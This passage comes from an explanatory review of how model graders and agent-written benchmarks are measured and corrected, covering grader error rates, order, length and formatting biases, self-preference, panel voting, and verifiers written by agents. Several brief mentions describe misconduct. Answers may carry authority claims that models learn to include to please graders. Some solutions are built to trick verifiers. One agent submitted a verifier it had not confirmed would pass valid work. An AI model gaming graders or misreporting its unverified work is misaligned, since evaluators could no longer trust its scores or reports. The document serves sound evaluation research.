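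The same relation can convert a minimum true pass rate into a minimum reported score, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does for a maximum failure rate. If a company wants to release a model only when its true pass rate is at least 80%, it should require a reported score of at least 91.8% from the lenient grader (0.75 + 0.21 × 0.8), plus a margin for uncertainty.

The formula becomes less reliable as its denominator shrinks. Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any random error in the reported score by almost five. It also magnifies errors in the estimated TNR. An estimate from 100 bad outputs is typically off by about four points, which moves the corrected score by about ten. With 200 labels, half for good outputs and half for bad, the corrected score has a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of about 11 points. If the corrected score is 50%, the true rate could easily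 be anywhere from 28% to 72%. For the stricter grader, the denominator is 0.86 and the standard error is only about two points. If TPR and TNR add up to exactly 100%, the grader passes good and bad outputs equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate.

Lee and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by choosing which labels to collect. They roughly estimate both error rates from about ten good and ten bad outputs, then use the remaining labels on whichever group contributes more to the uncertainty. For a lenient grader, that means finding more bad outputs.

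### Reusing the error rates for another model

Measuring the error rates once and applying them to every new model would save a lot of labelling, but it works only if the grader is equally accurate on each model's outputs. Fiedler (2026) tested whether this holds in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using exam questions answered by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured each grader by TPR + TNR − 1, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

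In mathematics, the grader Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 on Gemma's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's, a difference small enough to be chance. In biology it scored 0.18 and 0.53. Using one set of error rates for both models in biology could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out the truth. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting scores with shared rates was sometimes worse than leaving them uncorrected. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the grader's error rates separately on each model before comparing the models.

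Jain and colleagues also assumed that a grader's error rates stay the same from model to model, and it worked well for them. They fitted all the graders' error rates together, using the experts' labels for five models, and estimated the share of valid feedback from the sixth to within about 1.2 percentage points. The best voting rule was off by as much as 2.8 points. Without any expert labels, the fitted method was off by as much as 15.8 points. The assumption was probably safer here than for Fiedler's biology questions, because all the models were doing the same narrow task and all but one produced between 92% and 96% valid feedback.

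### Prediction-powered inference

Once staff have labelled a random sample, a team could ignore the grader and report the share that staff passed. At a true pass rate of 50%, 200 labels give this estimate a standard error of about 3.5 points, compared with 11 points for the lenient grader's corrected score. The corrected score is less precise here because the formula uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates and leaves out the share that staff passed.

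Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the labels and the grader's verdicts together. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, their estimate of the true pass rate is

the grader's average on all items + the average of (human − grader) on the labelled sample

Suppose the lenient grader passes 85.5% of 10,000 conversations. Staff label another 200 from the same source and pass 100 of them, while the grader passes 171. The staff's pass rate is 35.5 percentage points lower than the grader's, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 conversations is 85.5 − 35.5, or 50%.

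The large set of graded conversations makes the first average almost exact. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second average, and it grows with how much the difference between human and grader varies from one conversation to the next. With a very accurate grader, the difference is nearly always zero, so a small sample is enough. With the lenient grader, the difference is −1 in over a third of conversations and 0 in nearly all the others. These differences vary slightly more than the human verdicts themselves, so adding this grader makes the estimate a little less precise.

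*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixed this by multiplying the grader's contribution by a weight calculated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the grader. The table shows the standard errors for 10,000 graded items and 200 labels at a true pass rate of 50%.

| Method | Lenient grader (TNR 25%) | Stricter grader (TNR 90%) |
|---|---|---|
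| Human labels alone | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Correction formula | 11.4 points | 2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |
| The same with a tuned weight | 3.4 points | 1.8 points |

A team using only human labels would need about 675 of them to reach a standard error of 1.9 points, so the stricter grader saves about 475 labels. The lenient grader saves almost none, even with the best weight, and grading another million conversations with it would hardly help. Improving the grader's prompt or switching to a better model would be a better use of the money.

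*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tries to make a weak grader more useful by using only some of its verdicts. In its example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched 68% of about 55,000 human choices between two chatbot answers. The method trains a second program to predict where the model and people will agree, and uses the model's verdicts only there.

All these estimates depend on how the team picks the items to label. If staff label only conversations that look suspicious, the average difference in their sample is a poor estimate for the rest. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work in this area assumes that earlier results do not affect which items people label. The paper develops a ranking method for cases where they do, such as when a website collects more votes on models that are close together.

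The correction formula is still useful when a new batch contains more failures than the labelled sample did. Prediction-powered inference can then give a biased result, but the formula remains valid as long as the grader's two error rates have not changed. A team that can label a fresh random sample from each batch doesn't need to assume that the error rates have stayed the same.

### Planting errors

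If a team has too few labels for any of this, or its system fails so rarely that the sample contains hardly any bad outputs, it can make bad outputs by damaging good ones. Because the team knows what it damaged, it knows the correct grade for each one.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests graders that compare two answers. Software takes a good reference answer and damages it by cutting off the end, shuffling the sentences, changing numbers, removing names, or padding it with repeated sentences. The grader compares the original with the damaged version in both orders, and should prefer the original each time.

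KC tried the method on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which preferred the original in 81.5% of its choices in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, its verdicts in the two orders matched for only 48% of the pairs, compared with 63% in English. Testing the model only in English would have missed this weaker performance in Swahili. The figures are rough because each language had only ten reference answers.

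BabelJudge can also damage the transcript of an agent's work, for example by giving a tool the wrong input, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or removing a step. KC describes nine such changes but reports no results for them. With the refund agent, a team could take a good conversation and delete the payment from the database, but leave the message saying the money is on its way. If the grader still passes the conversation, it is not checking the payment. *Time to REFLECT* used the same approach on research agents.

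Somebody should check the damaged outputs before using them, since shuffling the sentences of a simple list may not make it worse. The bigger limitation is that planted errors tend to be more obvious than real ones. KC's changes do not include subtle factual mistakes or made-up content that reads fluently, both of which are common in the work of capable models. A grader may therefore catch 90% of the planted errors and far fewer of the real ones. A team that used that 90% as the TNR in the correction formula would correct the score too little and still report a pass rate that was too high.

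## Systematic errors of model graders: order, length, authorship and shared mistakes

A model grader may favour the answer it reads first, the longer answer, the one with more bullet points or the one it wrote itself. Grading more outputs averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove these biases. Researchers detect them by changing a detail that should not matter, such as the order of two answers, and counting how many verdicts change. Most studies stop there, so the causes are less well understood than the effects. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) goes further and looks for the cause in the grader's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads.

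### Verdicts that change between identical runs

A model grader can give different verdicts on the same input. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely word, but tiny rounding differences on the provider's computers can still change which word it picks when two are almost equally likely.

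Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of answers and asked them 50 times which answer in each pair was better. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. Most pairs were much more stable, with medians of 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but each model had eight pairs on which the figure was above 20%.

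The 13.6% is probably higher than most teams would see. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, left the temperature at its default of 1, and shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the flips come from order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested a fixed model version at temperature 0, and two runs disagreed on about 5% of comparisons in two chatbot benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. All of the disagreement came from about 13% of the comparisons, where two runs gave different verdicts roughly 40% of the time.

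Some newer graders also change their verdicts when they grade the same pair of answers again. Han and Kim (*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, 2026) had five models grade 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They ran each grader three times on 500 of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every pair, Claude Opus 5.5 on 87% of them and GPT-6 Luna on 81%. Flash-Lite ran at temperature 0, a setting that the other two models don't support.

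The remedy is to ask several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Running every pair 11 times is expensive, but the first few runs already agree on most pairs, so a team can save most of the money by repeating only the close calls. If the verdicts still split almost evenly, a tie is the accurate result. When Yagubyan's graders scored the answers separately, the two answers in a pair were typically less than half a point apart on a ten-point scale, yet the same graders kept picking winners when comparing them.

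### Order

Researchers can test for order bias by showing the grader each pair of answers in both orders. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with pairs of identical answers. All five models chose the first answer and the second at rates that differed by at most four percentage points, and Soumik concludes that order bias is now negligible.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because two identical answers are easy to grade as a tie. On real pairs, the five graders in Han and Kim's study gave different verdicts in the two orders 11% to 22% of the time. Some of those verdicts would have changed on a second run in the same order, but for most of the graders, swapping the order changed more verdicts than repeating the run did. Norman and colleagues found a stronger order effect in Qwen 3 8B, as the previous section described.

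The usual remedy is to grade each pair in both orders, keep the verdict if the two agree, and otherwise call a tie. This doubles the cost and can make the results worse. Soumik tried it on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels fell from 73% to 62%, and the other four models also did worse. The tie rule caused the drop because LLMBar has no ties. When a grader picks the right answer in only one of the two orders, a single call is right half the time, but a tie is always wrong. For tasks with one correct answer, a team should send split verdicts to a stronger grader or a person instead of recording them as ties.

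### Length and formatting

A longer answer is often more complete, so a grader that prefers it may be responding to quality. Soumik ran two tests to separate the effect of length from that of quality. In the first, a model padded 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding new facts. In the second, software cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length. If a grader scores only quality, padding should leave its scores unchanged and cuts should lower them.

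All five models preferred the complete answer to the truncated one in at least 88% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded answer more often than the original by 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter answer by 12 points. The graders that Norman and colleagues tested had almost no preference for either length, so a team has to test its own grader to know whether it favors longer answers, shorter ones or neither.

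Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik wrote the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the formatted version by 76 points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68 and GPT-4o by only 10. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every model grader except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

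GPT-4o did less well in a different test of formatting. Researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, and GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). Changes in length reversed 36.6% of its choices.

The simplest remedy is a few lines of code that strip the formatting from every answer before grading. This doesn't work when the user asked for a table. Asking the grader to reason step by step also helped in Soumik's study, but it only reduced Claude's preference for formatted answers from 68 points to 49. None of the remedies reduced length bias in every model.

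### Claims about the source

A label such as "written by an expert" enters the grader's prompt as text, like the answer itself, and the grader may treat it as evidence of quality. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested twelve such cues on graders that compare two pieces of code, without changing the code. The cues included appeals to authority, statements that one version was a refinement, visible model names and irrelevant distractions.

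Several cues made the grader more likely to choose a particular answer. Its accuracy rose when that answer was correct and fell substantially when it was wrong, so a team that measures accuracy on a badly balanced test set could mistake bias for skill. The largest change for a GPT-based grader came from a distraction that reduced its accuracy at comparing software tests from 77% to 63%.

Code can easily remove model names and other labels before grading, but not claims inside the answer, which a model may learn to include because they please the grader. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a second model inspect the first grader's reasoning before giving the final verdict. GPT-4o was best at correcting for claimed authority, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, for sycophancy. Kimi K2.5 resisted several biases better than any other model when it graded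 alone, but it was poor at catching them in another model's reasoning. The method adds at least one model call per verdict and, since models differ in which biases they correct well, works best if the team already knows which bias to expect.

### Leniency

The average MT-Bench score in *Pinned and Still Unstable* was 9.58 out of 10. A high average alone doesn't prove that the grader was too generous, because the answers may have been good, but it leaves little room to distinguish a good answer from an excellent one.

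To test whether a grader is too lenient, people can give it work that is known to be bad, such as the invalid feedback that most of Jain and colleagues' graders accepted. A likely reason for leniency is that a grader has to find a specific fault before it can reject an answer, and a grader that can't solve the problem itself may not find one. If leniency raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of models stays the same, but a fixed pass mark becomes too easy to reach. A reference answer makes faults easier to spot, and the correction formula in the previous section can adjust the final score, but both need work from people who know the subject.

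### Self-preference, or a correct judgment of one's own answer

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If Claude writes the better answer to 70% of questions, a perfect grader would choose Claude's answer 70% of the time, even if that grader were Claude. The bias is the preference that remains after adjusting for quality, and studies differ mainly in how they make that adjustment.

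*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a grader's scores for its own answers with gold judgments of the same answers, which somebody has to supply. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for gold judgments by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

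Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one by another model, with each pair shown in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often the model picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they took pairs written by two other models, named one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the grader picked the target both times. Self-preference is the first rate minus the second.

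| Grader | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat (Meituan) | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias either way. Llama 3.2 3B was one of those three, but its result doesn't show that it graded fairly. It almost never chose the same answer when the order of the answers was reversed, so it had no stable preference to measure.

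The study has two weaknesses. First, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, which is more than twice the cutoff for calling two answers equal, so some of the pairs treated as equal were probably unequal. Second, the baseline corrects for how decisive a grader is, but not for its style preferences. A model that scores bullet points highly and also writes them will appear to favour itself even if it cannot tell who wrote the answer.

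Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested another innocent explanation for why graders choose their own answers. A model that gets a question wrong will probably also have trouble grading answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer out of confusion. The researchers therefore replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader chooses the replacement just as often, authorship does not explain the choice.

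On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B assigned its own wrong answers a 65% chance of being better than a correct answer. It assigned other models' wrong answers about 42%, a self-preference of 23 percentage points. On mathematics problems, it was slightly less likely to choose its own wrong answers than those of other models. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained. Most of the graders were older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

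*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) links self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. A simpler explanation, from a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that a model has to work out its own answer to a question before it can grade someone else's or its own earlier one. This new answer, including any mistakes, is more likely to match the model's earlier answer than another model's.

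For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether Claude models grade a transcript more leniently when told it came from Claude. The models scored the safety of an agent's behaviour on a ten-point scale, and the prompt attributed each transcript to either Claude or another company's model. All the transcripts actually came from one weaker model that was not among the graders. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.1 points, which could be chance.

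These results are compatible with the large biases found in the study of 20 models. Yang and colleagues gave graders unlabeled text that the graders had written themselves, while Anthropic gave them another model's text with a label. A grader that ignores the name Claude may still prefer answers that read like its own, and Anthropic's test would miss this. The studies also used different scales. When two answers are almost equal, a slight preference can decide the choice nearly every time, but the same preference might change a score out of ten by only a fraction of a point.

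The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same grader. Haiku 4.5 favoured the Claude label in Anthropic's test, but in Han and Kim's study, which used no labels, it was harder on Anthropic's models than human voters were, by 14 points relative to its treatment of other companies' models. By the same measure, Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's models by 17 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured Google's by 19. These figures compare graders with voters, who may themselves be wrong. Still, the choice of grader can change a ranking considerably. Voters put Claude Opus 4 seventh out of nine models, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 put it fourth.

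Using a grader from a different company than the models under test is an easy but incomplete remedy for self-preference, since a grader can also favour models trained on data it produced. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found this problem to be widespread. Yang and colleagues had graders choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority verdict. This removed 31.5% of self-preference on average.

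### Nine ways of prompting and combining graders

Soumik's main experiment used the same five models to compare nine ways of grading, including a minimal prompt as the baseline, swapping the order, a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and several combinations. The table shows how four of these methods changed agreement with the correct or human labels, averaged over the five models, with the range in brackets. LLMBar is the set of misleading pairs described above.

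| Method | Calls | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order; disagreement is a tie | 2 | +2.1 points (+0.7 to +4.7) | −6.1 points (−11.1 to −1.5) |
| Rubric with five criteria | 1 | +1.0 (−1.0 to +2.2) | −1.4 (−8.0 to +2.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | +2.2 (+0.2 to +7.2) | +4.6 (0 to +13.0) |
| Reasoning, rubric and swap together | 2 | +4.7 (−0.5 to +11.5) | −4.6 (−13.0 to +4.0) |

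Step-by-step reasoning was the only one of the four that never reduced agreement. The combined method was best on MT-Bench, where it let a cheap model overtake more expensive ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71% agreement at about a tenth of a cent per verdict, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same method at roughly 15 times the price. On LLMBar, the combined method reduced agreement for three of the five models, because it uses the same tie rule as the plain swap, which lowers agreement on a test without ties.

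Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Only five of the 20 improvements on MT-Bench were statistically significant, even before Soumik corrected for the number of comparisons. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and many current models reason before answering by default, so a team using one may already have most of the benefit.

A grader can agree more with people without becoming less biased. The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, but its preference for formatted text rose slightly, from 68 points to 73. Zhao and colleagues include prompts for step-by-step reasoning among the cues that can push a grader of code towards the wrong answer. They recommend reporting both a grader's accuracy and how much its verdicts change under such cues.

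### Panels and shared mistakes

Another common remedy is to have a panel of different models vote. Suppose three graders are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Exactly two are wrong 9.6% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single grader. But if all three are always wrong about the same items, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and the team has paid three times as much for the same result.

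Real panels fall between these extremes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on three collections of short reasoning questions. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the task is to decide which of two explanations fits a story better. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority verdict as the correct answer.

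The average correlation between two models' errors on MNLI was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

effective votes = number of graders / (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation)

For nine graders, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more similar models could not raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. If the three graders in the example above shared a single verdict in 39% of cases and judged independently in the rest, their verdicts would have a correlation of 0.39 and the majority would be wrong about 14% of the time.

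| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted for nine independent graders | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The panel only matched its best member on MNLI and did clearly worse than its best member on the other two datasets. All nine models were wrong on about 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The difficulty of the questions explains only a small part of this overlap. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, or using a more elaborate statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one whose members made independent errors.

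The comparison is a little unfair to panels, because a team without gold labels doesn't know which grader is best. On MNLI, single models were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel was on average 4.5 points better than a grader chosen at random. A panel helps more when the team would otherwise have chosen a poor grader than when it would have chosen a good one.

Other studies had similar results. Kohli cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer up to 60% of the time on some benchmarks. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects people's opinions of advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight models did about as well as the best single model. Han and Kim's five graders together ranked the nine chatbots less accurately than either of the two best graders did alone.

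Han and Kim also found that three graders from different companies all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of pairs, compared with the 3.5% that independent errors would produce. This is weaker evidence than Kohli's because each pair had only one vote. If a visitor to the website chose the worse answer, all three graders could disagree with the vote and be right.

Agreement between two graders from different companies is limited evidence that both are right. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the voters on which chatbot was better in 22 of 23 comparisons, and both made the same mistake in the remaining one. GPT-6 Luna, with its reasoning switched off, reached a clear conclusion in 14 comparisons and matched the voters in only seven of them. When Han and Kim also required Haiku to agree, eight conclusions remained and seven were correct, but the other 15 comparisons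 had no conclusion.

A team without human labels could not have known which of these graders to trust, even by collecting more verdicts. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per comparison to reliably reproduce the voters' preference in 22 of the 23 cases. Luna failed to do so in 16 cases at every sample size Han and Kim tried, up to 100 verdicts per comparison.

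## Having agents write test tasks and answer checks

To write a test, an agent has to produce a task, a correct answer and a check that tells good solutions from bad ones. A mistake in any of these gives models wrong scores, even if the team runs the test carefully.

Early model-written tests contained mistakes that a careful reader would have caught. The collection that Perez and colleagues published in 2022 includes a set of questions about risks from advanced AI, about a third written by people and the rest by a language model. A few of the model-written answer options included labels such as "(CORRECT)" or "(PICK THIS)". Some items had no question, others appeared more than ten times, and the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were reversed. Claude 3 Haiku was scored as giving the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions about power and 88% of the model-written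 ones. The reversed key may explain much of that gap, since correcting it would change 88% to 12%, but results for the two groups of questions also differed significantly on most other topics. When a 2024 model wrote new questions on subjects people had chosen, the average gap shrank to two or three points.

An agent now chooses source material, drafts the task, writes a reference solution and a verifier, and has other models attempt the task. It repairs or discards tasks that don't work, and people review those that remain.

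### Source material and the first draft

In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to build SkillGenBench, which tests whether a model can turn a code repository or a long manual into a *skill*, a reusable package of instructions for an agent. They prefer sources whose rules are scattered over several files or chapters, so no single passage contains the answer. A model maps the source, proposes a practical tool someone could build from it, and writes a task and test cases for that tool.

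Suppose the source is the staff manual of the shop in the refund example, and the task is to write a program that decides refund requests. The manual caps refunds at 100 dollars. If the task mentions the cap, a model can apply it without reading the manual, so the task has leaked part of the answer. If the task doesn't say whether the program should return "reject" or "denied", a correct program can fail for using the other word. Zhou and colleagues therefore instruct the model that writes the task to leave out the source's figures but describe every input and output in full.

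A model may also know the rules already from its training data. To check this, Zhou and colleagues have a strong model such as GPT-5 attempt each task without the source. If the model passes at least 20% of the time, the task goes back for rewriting. It also goes back if the model passes at least half the time with the complete source, because the task is then too easy.

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that builds test tasks from code changes made by the company's programmers. The model under test receives the title and summary of a change and has to write the code. GPT-5.5 then grades the result by comparing it with the programmers' version. The code is private, so public models were probably not trained on it.

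However, a summary of a code change often makes a poor set of instructions. Three engineers reviewed 30 of the tasks and rated 15 as good, 9 as acceptable and 6 as poor. Four of the six poor tasks were unclear or left out necessary details. The engineers also judged 5 of 58 grader verdicts to be wrong. In all five, the grader wrongly failed the model for not guessing something that the programmers' code contained but the task description omitted, such as the priority of certain items.

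### The reference solution

In SkillGenBench, one model writes the task, a reference program and the expected output of each test case together. If it misreads a refund cap as 1,000 dollars, for example, the program and the expected outputs will agree but both will be wrong. An agent then writes a reference skill and revises it based on its results on these test cases, so the skill could end up with the same wrong cap and this stage may not reveal the mistake.

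A reference solution is safer if it comes from somewhere else, as the programmers' own code does at Meta. An agent can also build the data around a known answer. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has agents write tasks in scientific data analysis. In one task, the solver has to count the molecules in a sample using short genetic tags attached to them. The agent that wrote the task changed some letters in the tags to imitate sequencing errors, so one molecule could appear under several slightly different tags. Because it had added the errors itself, it didn't have to untangle them to get the right total. In all three trial runs, the solver counted the variants as separate molecules.

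### Verifiers that reject good solutions

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents write answer checks. An agent received a task and its environment, and wrote a program that should pass every valid solution and fail every invalid one. The 222 tasks came from six public benchmarks and involved calling tools correctly, changing the state of an environment such as a shop's database, or repairing code. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden test solutions. Of these, 1,566 were valid, including alternatives to the standard solution, and 3,427 were invalid, including 798 attempts to trick the program.

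The main score, normalized balanced accuracy, is TPR + TNR − 100, with both rates in percent, so a score of 0 is no better than chance. The 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Normalized balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
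| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. They did worst when the verifier had to judge changes to an environment, as in the refund example. In those cases they accepted 27.7% of valid solutions on average, compared with 40.2% for code and 79.2% for tool calls.

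In the detailed records of nine models, 88 to 96% of all false fails came from verifiers that rejected every solution. GPT-6 Astra wrote verifiers for all 222 tasks under each of four settings, and each time 68 to 75 of the verifiers rejected every solution. Such a verifier scores 100% on rejecting invalid solutions, so broken verifiers partly account for the high figures in the table's third column.

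A simple safeguard would be to run one solution known to be correct through each verifier, which would expose any that reject everything. The agents in the study had no such solution and had to write their own.

The agents tested their verifiers, but often in a way that could not reveal the mistake. Suppose the refund agent has a tool that takes an order number, an amount and, optionally, a payment method. If the payment method is missing, the tool refunds the card the customer paid with. The task is to refund 40 dollars for order 17 to that card. Another agent overlooks that the payment method is optional and writes a verifier that looks for the words "original card". It then tests the verifier on three solutions it wrote itself.

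| Solution | Correct? | Verifier's verdict | Did the agent test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 17, 40 dollars, original card | Yes | Pass | Yes |
| Order 17, 400 dollars, original card | No | Fail | Yes |
| Order 17, 40 dollars, gift card | No | Fail | Yes |
| Order 17, 40 dollars | Yes | Fail | No |

All three of the agent's tests give the right verdict, yet the verifier fails a correct solution. The agent wrongly believed that the payment method was compulsory, so it included one in every solution it wrote. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. More invalid solutions would not help either, because the verifier can reject them for good reasons and still contain the unjustified condition. To find the mistake, the agent has to check which part of the task requires each condition, then try a solution that differs in something the task leaves open. Yin and colleagues found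 the same mistake in a verifier written by Qwen3.7 Plus, which treated a missing optional value as empty instead of using the default.

They also read the code and transcripts behind 16 faulty verifiers that GPT-6 Astra wrote. They chose these cases to explain the failures, not to measure how common each cause is. For eight verifiers, the agent had tested only solutions that its mistaken condition allowed. For the other eight, none of the valid solutions it tried had ever passed.

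One of those eight was for a banking task. The agent listed the tools that a solution may use but left out a harmless one that looks up a customer's past disputes, so its verifier failed all nine valid solutions in the hidden set. The agent's own test solution didn't use that tool, but it also failed because the agent had used up the 20 runs it was allowed in the task environment. In its final message, the agent acknowledged that it had not confirmed that a valid solution would pass, but it submitted the verifier anyway.

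More reasoning made this shortage worse. At a high effort setting, GPT-6 Astra used up its 20 runs on 77 of 127 tasks, compared with 4 at a low setting, and its overall score rose by only half a point. A successful run can help an agent write a better verifier. For a shop task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two verifiers, using different agent software. For one, it first carried out the requested exchange and recorded the resulting database, and that verifier accepted all nine valid solutions. For the other, it never got the exchange to run, and that verifier accepted none. Both verifiers rejected all eight invalid solutions, so testing them only on invalid solutions would not have revealed the difference.

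Yin and colleagues recommend setting aside some runs to test the finished verifier and treating any test that could not run as unresolved. They have not yet measured how much these steps help.

A verifier can also be too loose. Verifiers written by the 19 models accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of the attempts to trick them. A low rate alone doesn't show that a verifier is good, because it may also reject valid solutions. On tasks that change an environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the tricks but only 23% of the valid solutions.

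Published benchmarks have loose checks too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of faults in the original material. In 35 cases, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. In another, the check treated a browser's failure to start as evidence that a web page was safe. The researchers also looked for gaps in their own test solutions by disabling one condition of a verifier at a time and checking whether any solution's verdict changed. If no verdict changes, the solutions don't test that condition.

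### Trial runs

Trial runs show whether a task is too easy, but using them to select tasks can distort the results. Kim and colleagues ask the model that wrote a task to attempt it three times. They call the task easy if every attempt matches the reference answer and hard if none does. An agent revises the task for up to ten rounds, and they prefer the hardest version.

A task with a wrong reference answer also counts as hard, because correct solutions never match that answer. A model judge therefore reads the attempts and decides whether the question and data support only one answer. But the judge is the same model that wrote and attempted the task, so it may make the same mistake that produced the wrong answer.

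Choosing tasks that a particular model fails puts that model at a disadvantage, even if every reference answer is right. Kim and colleagues built one benchmark with Claude Opus 4.8 and another with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the accuracy of four models, averaged over computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging.

| Model tested | Tasks written by Opus 4.8 | Tasks written by GPT-5.6 Sol |
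|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 84.7% |

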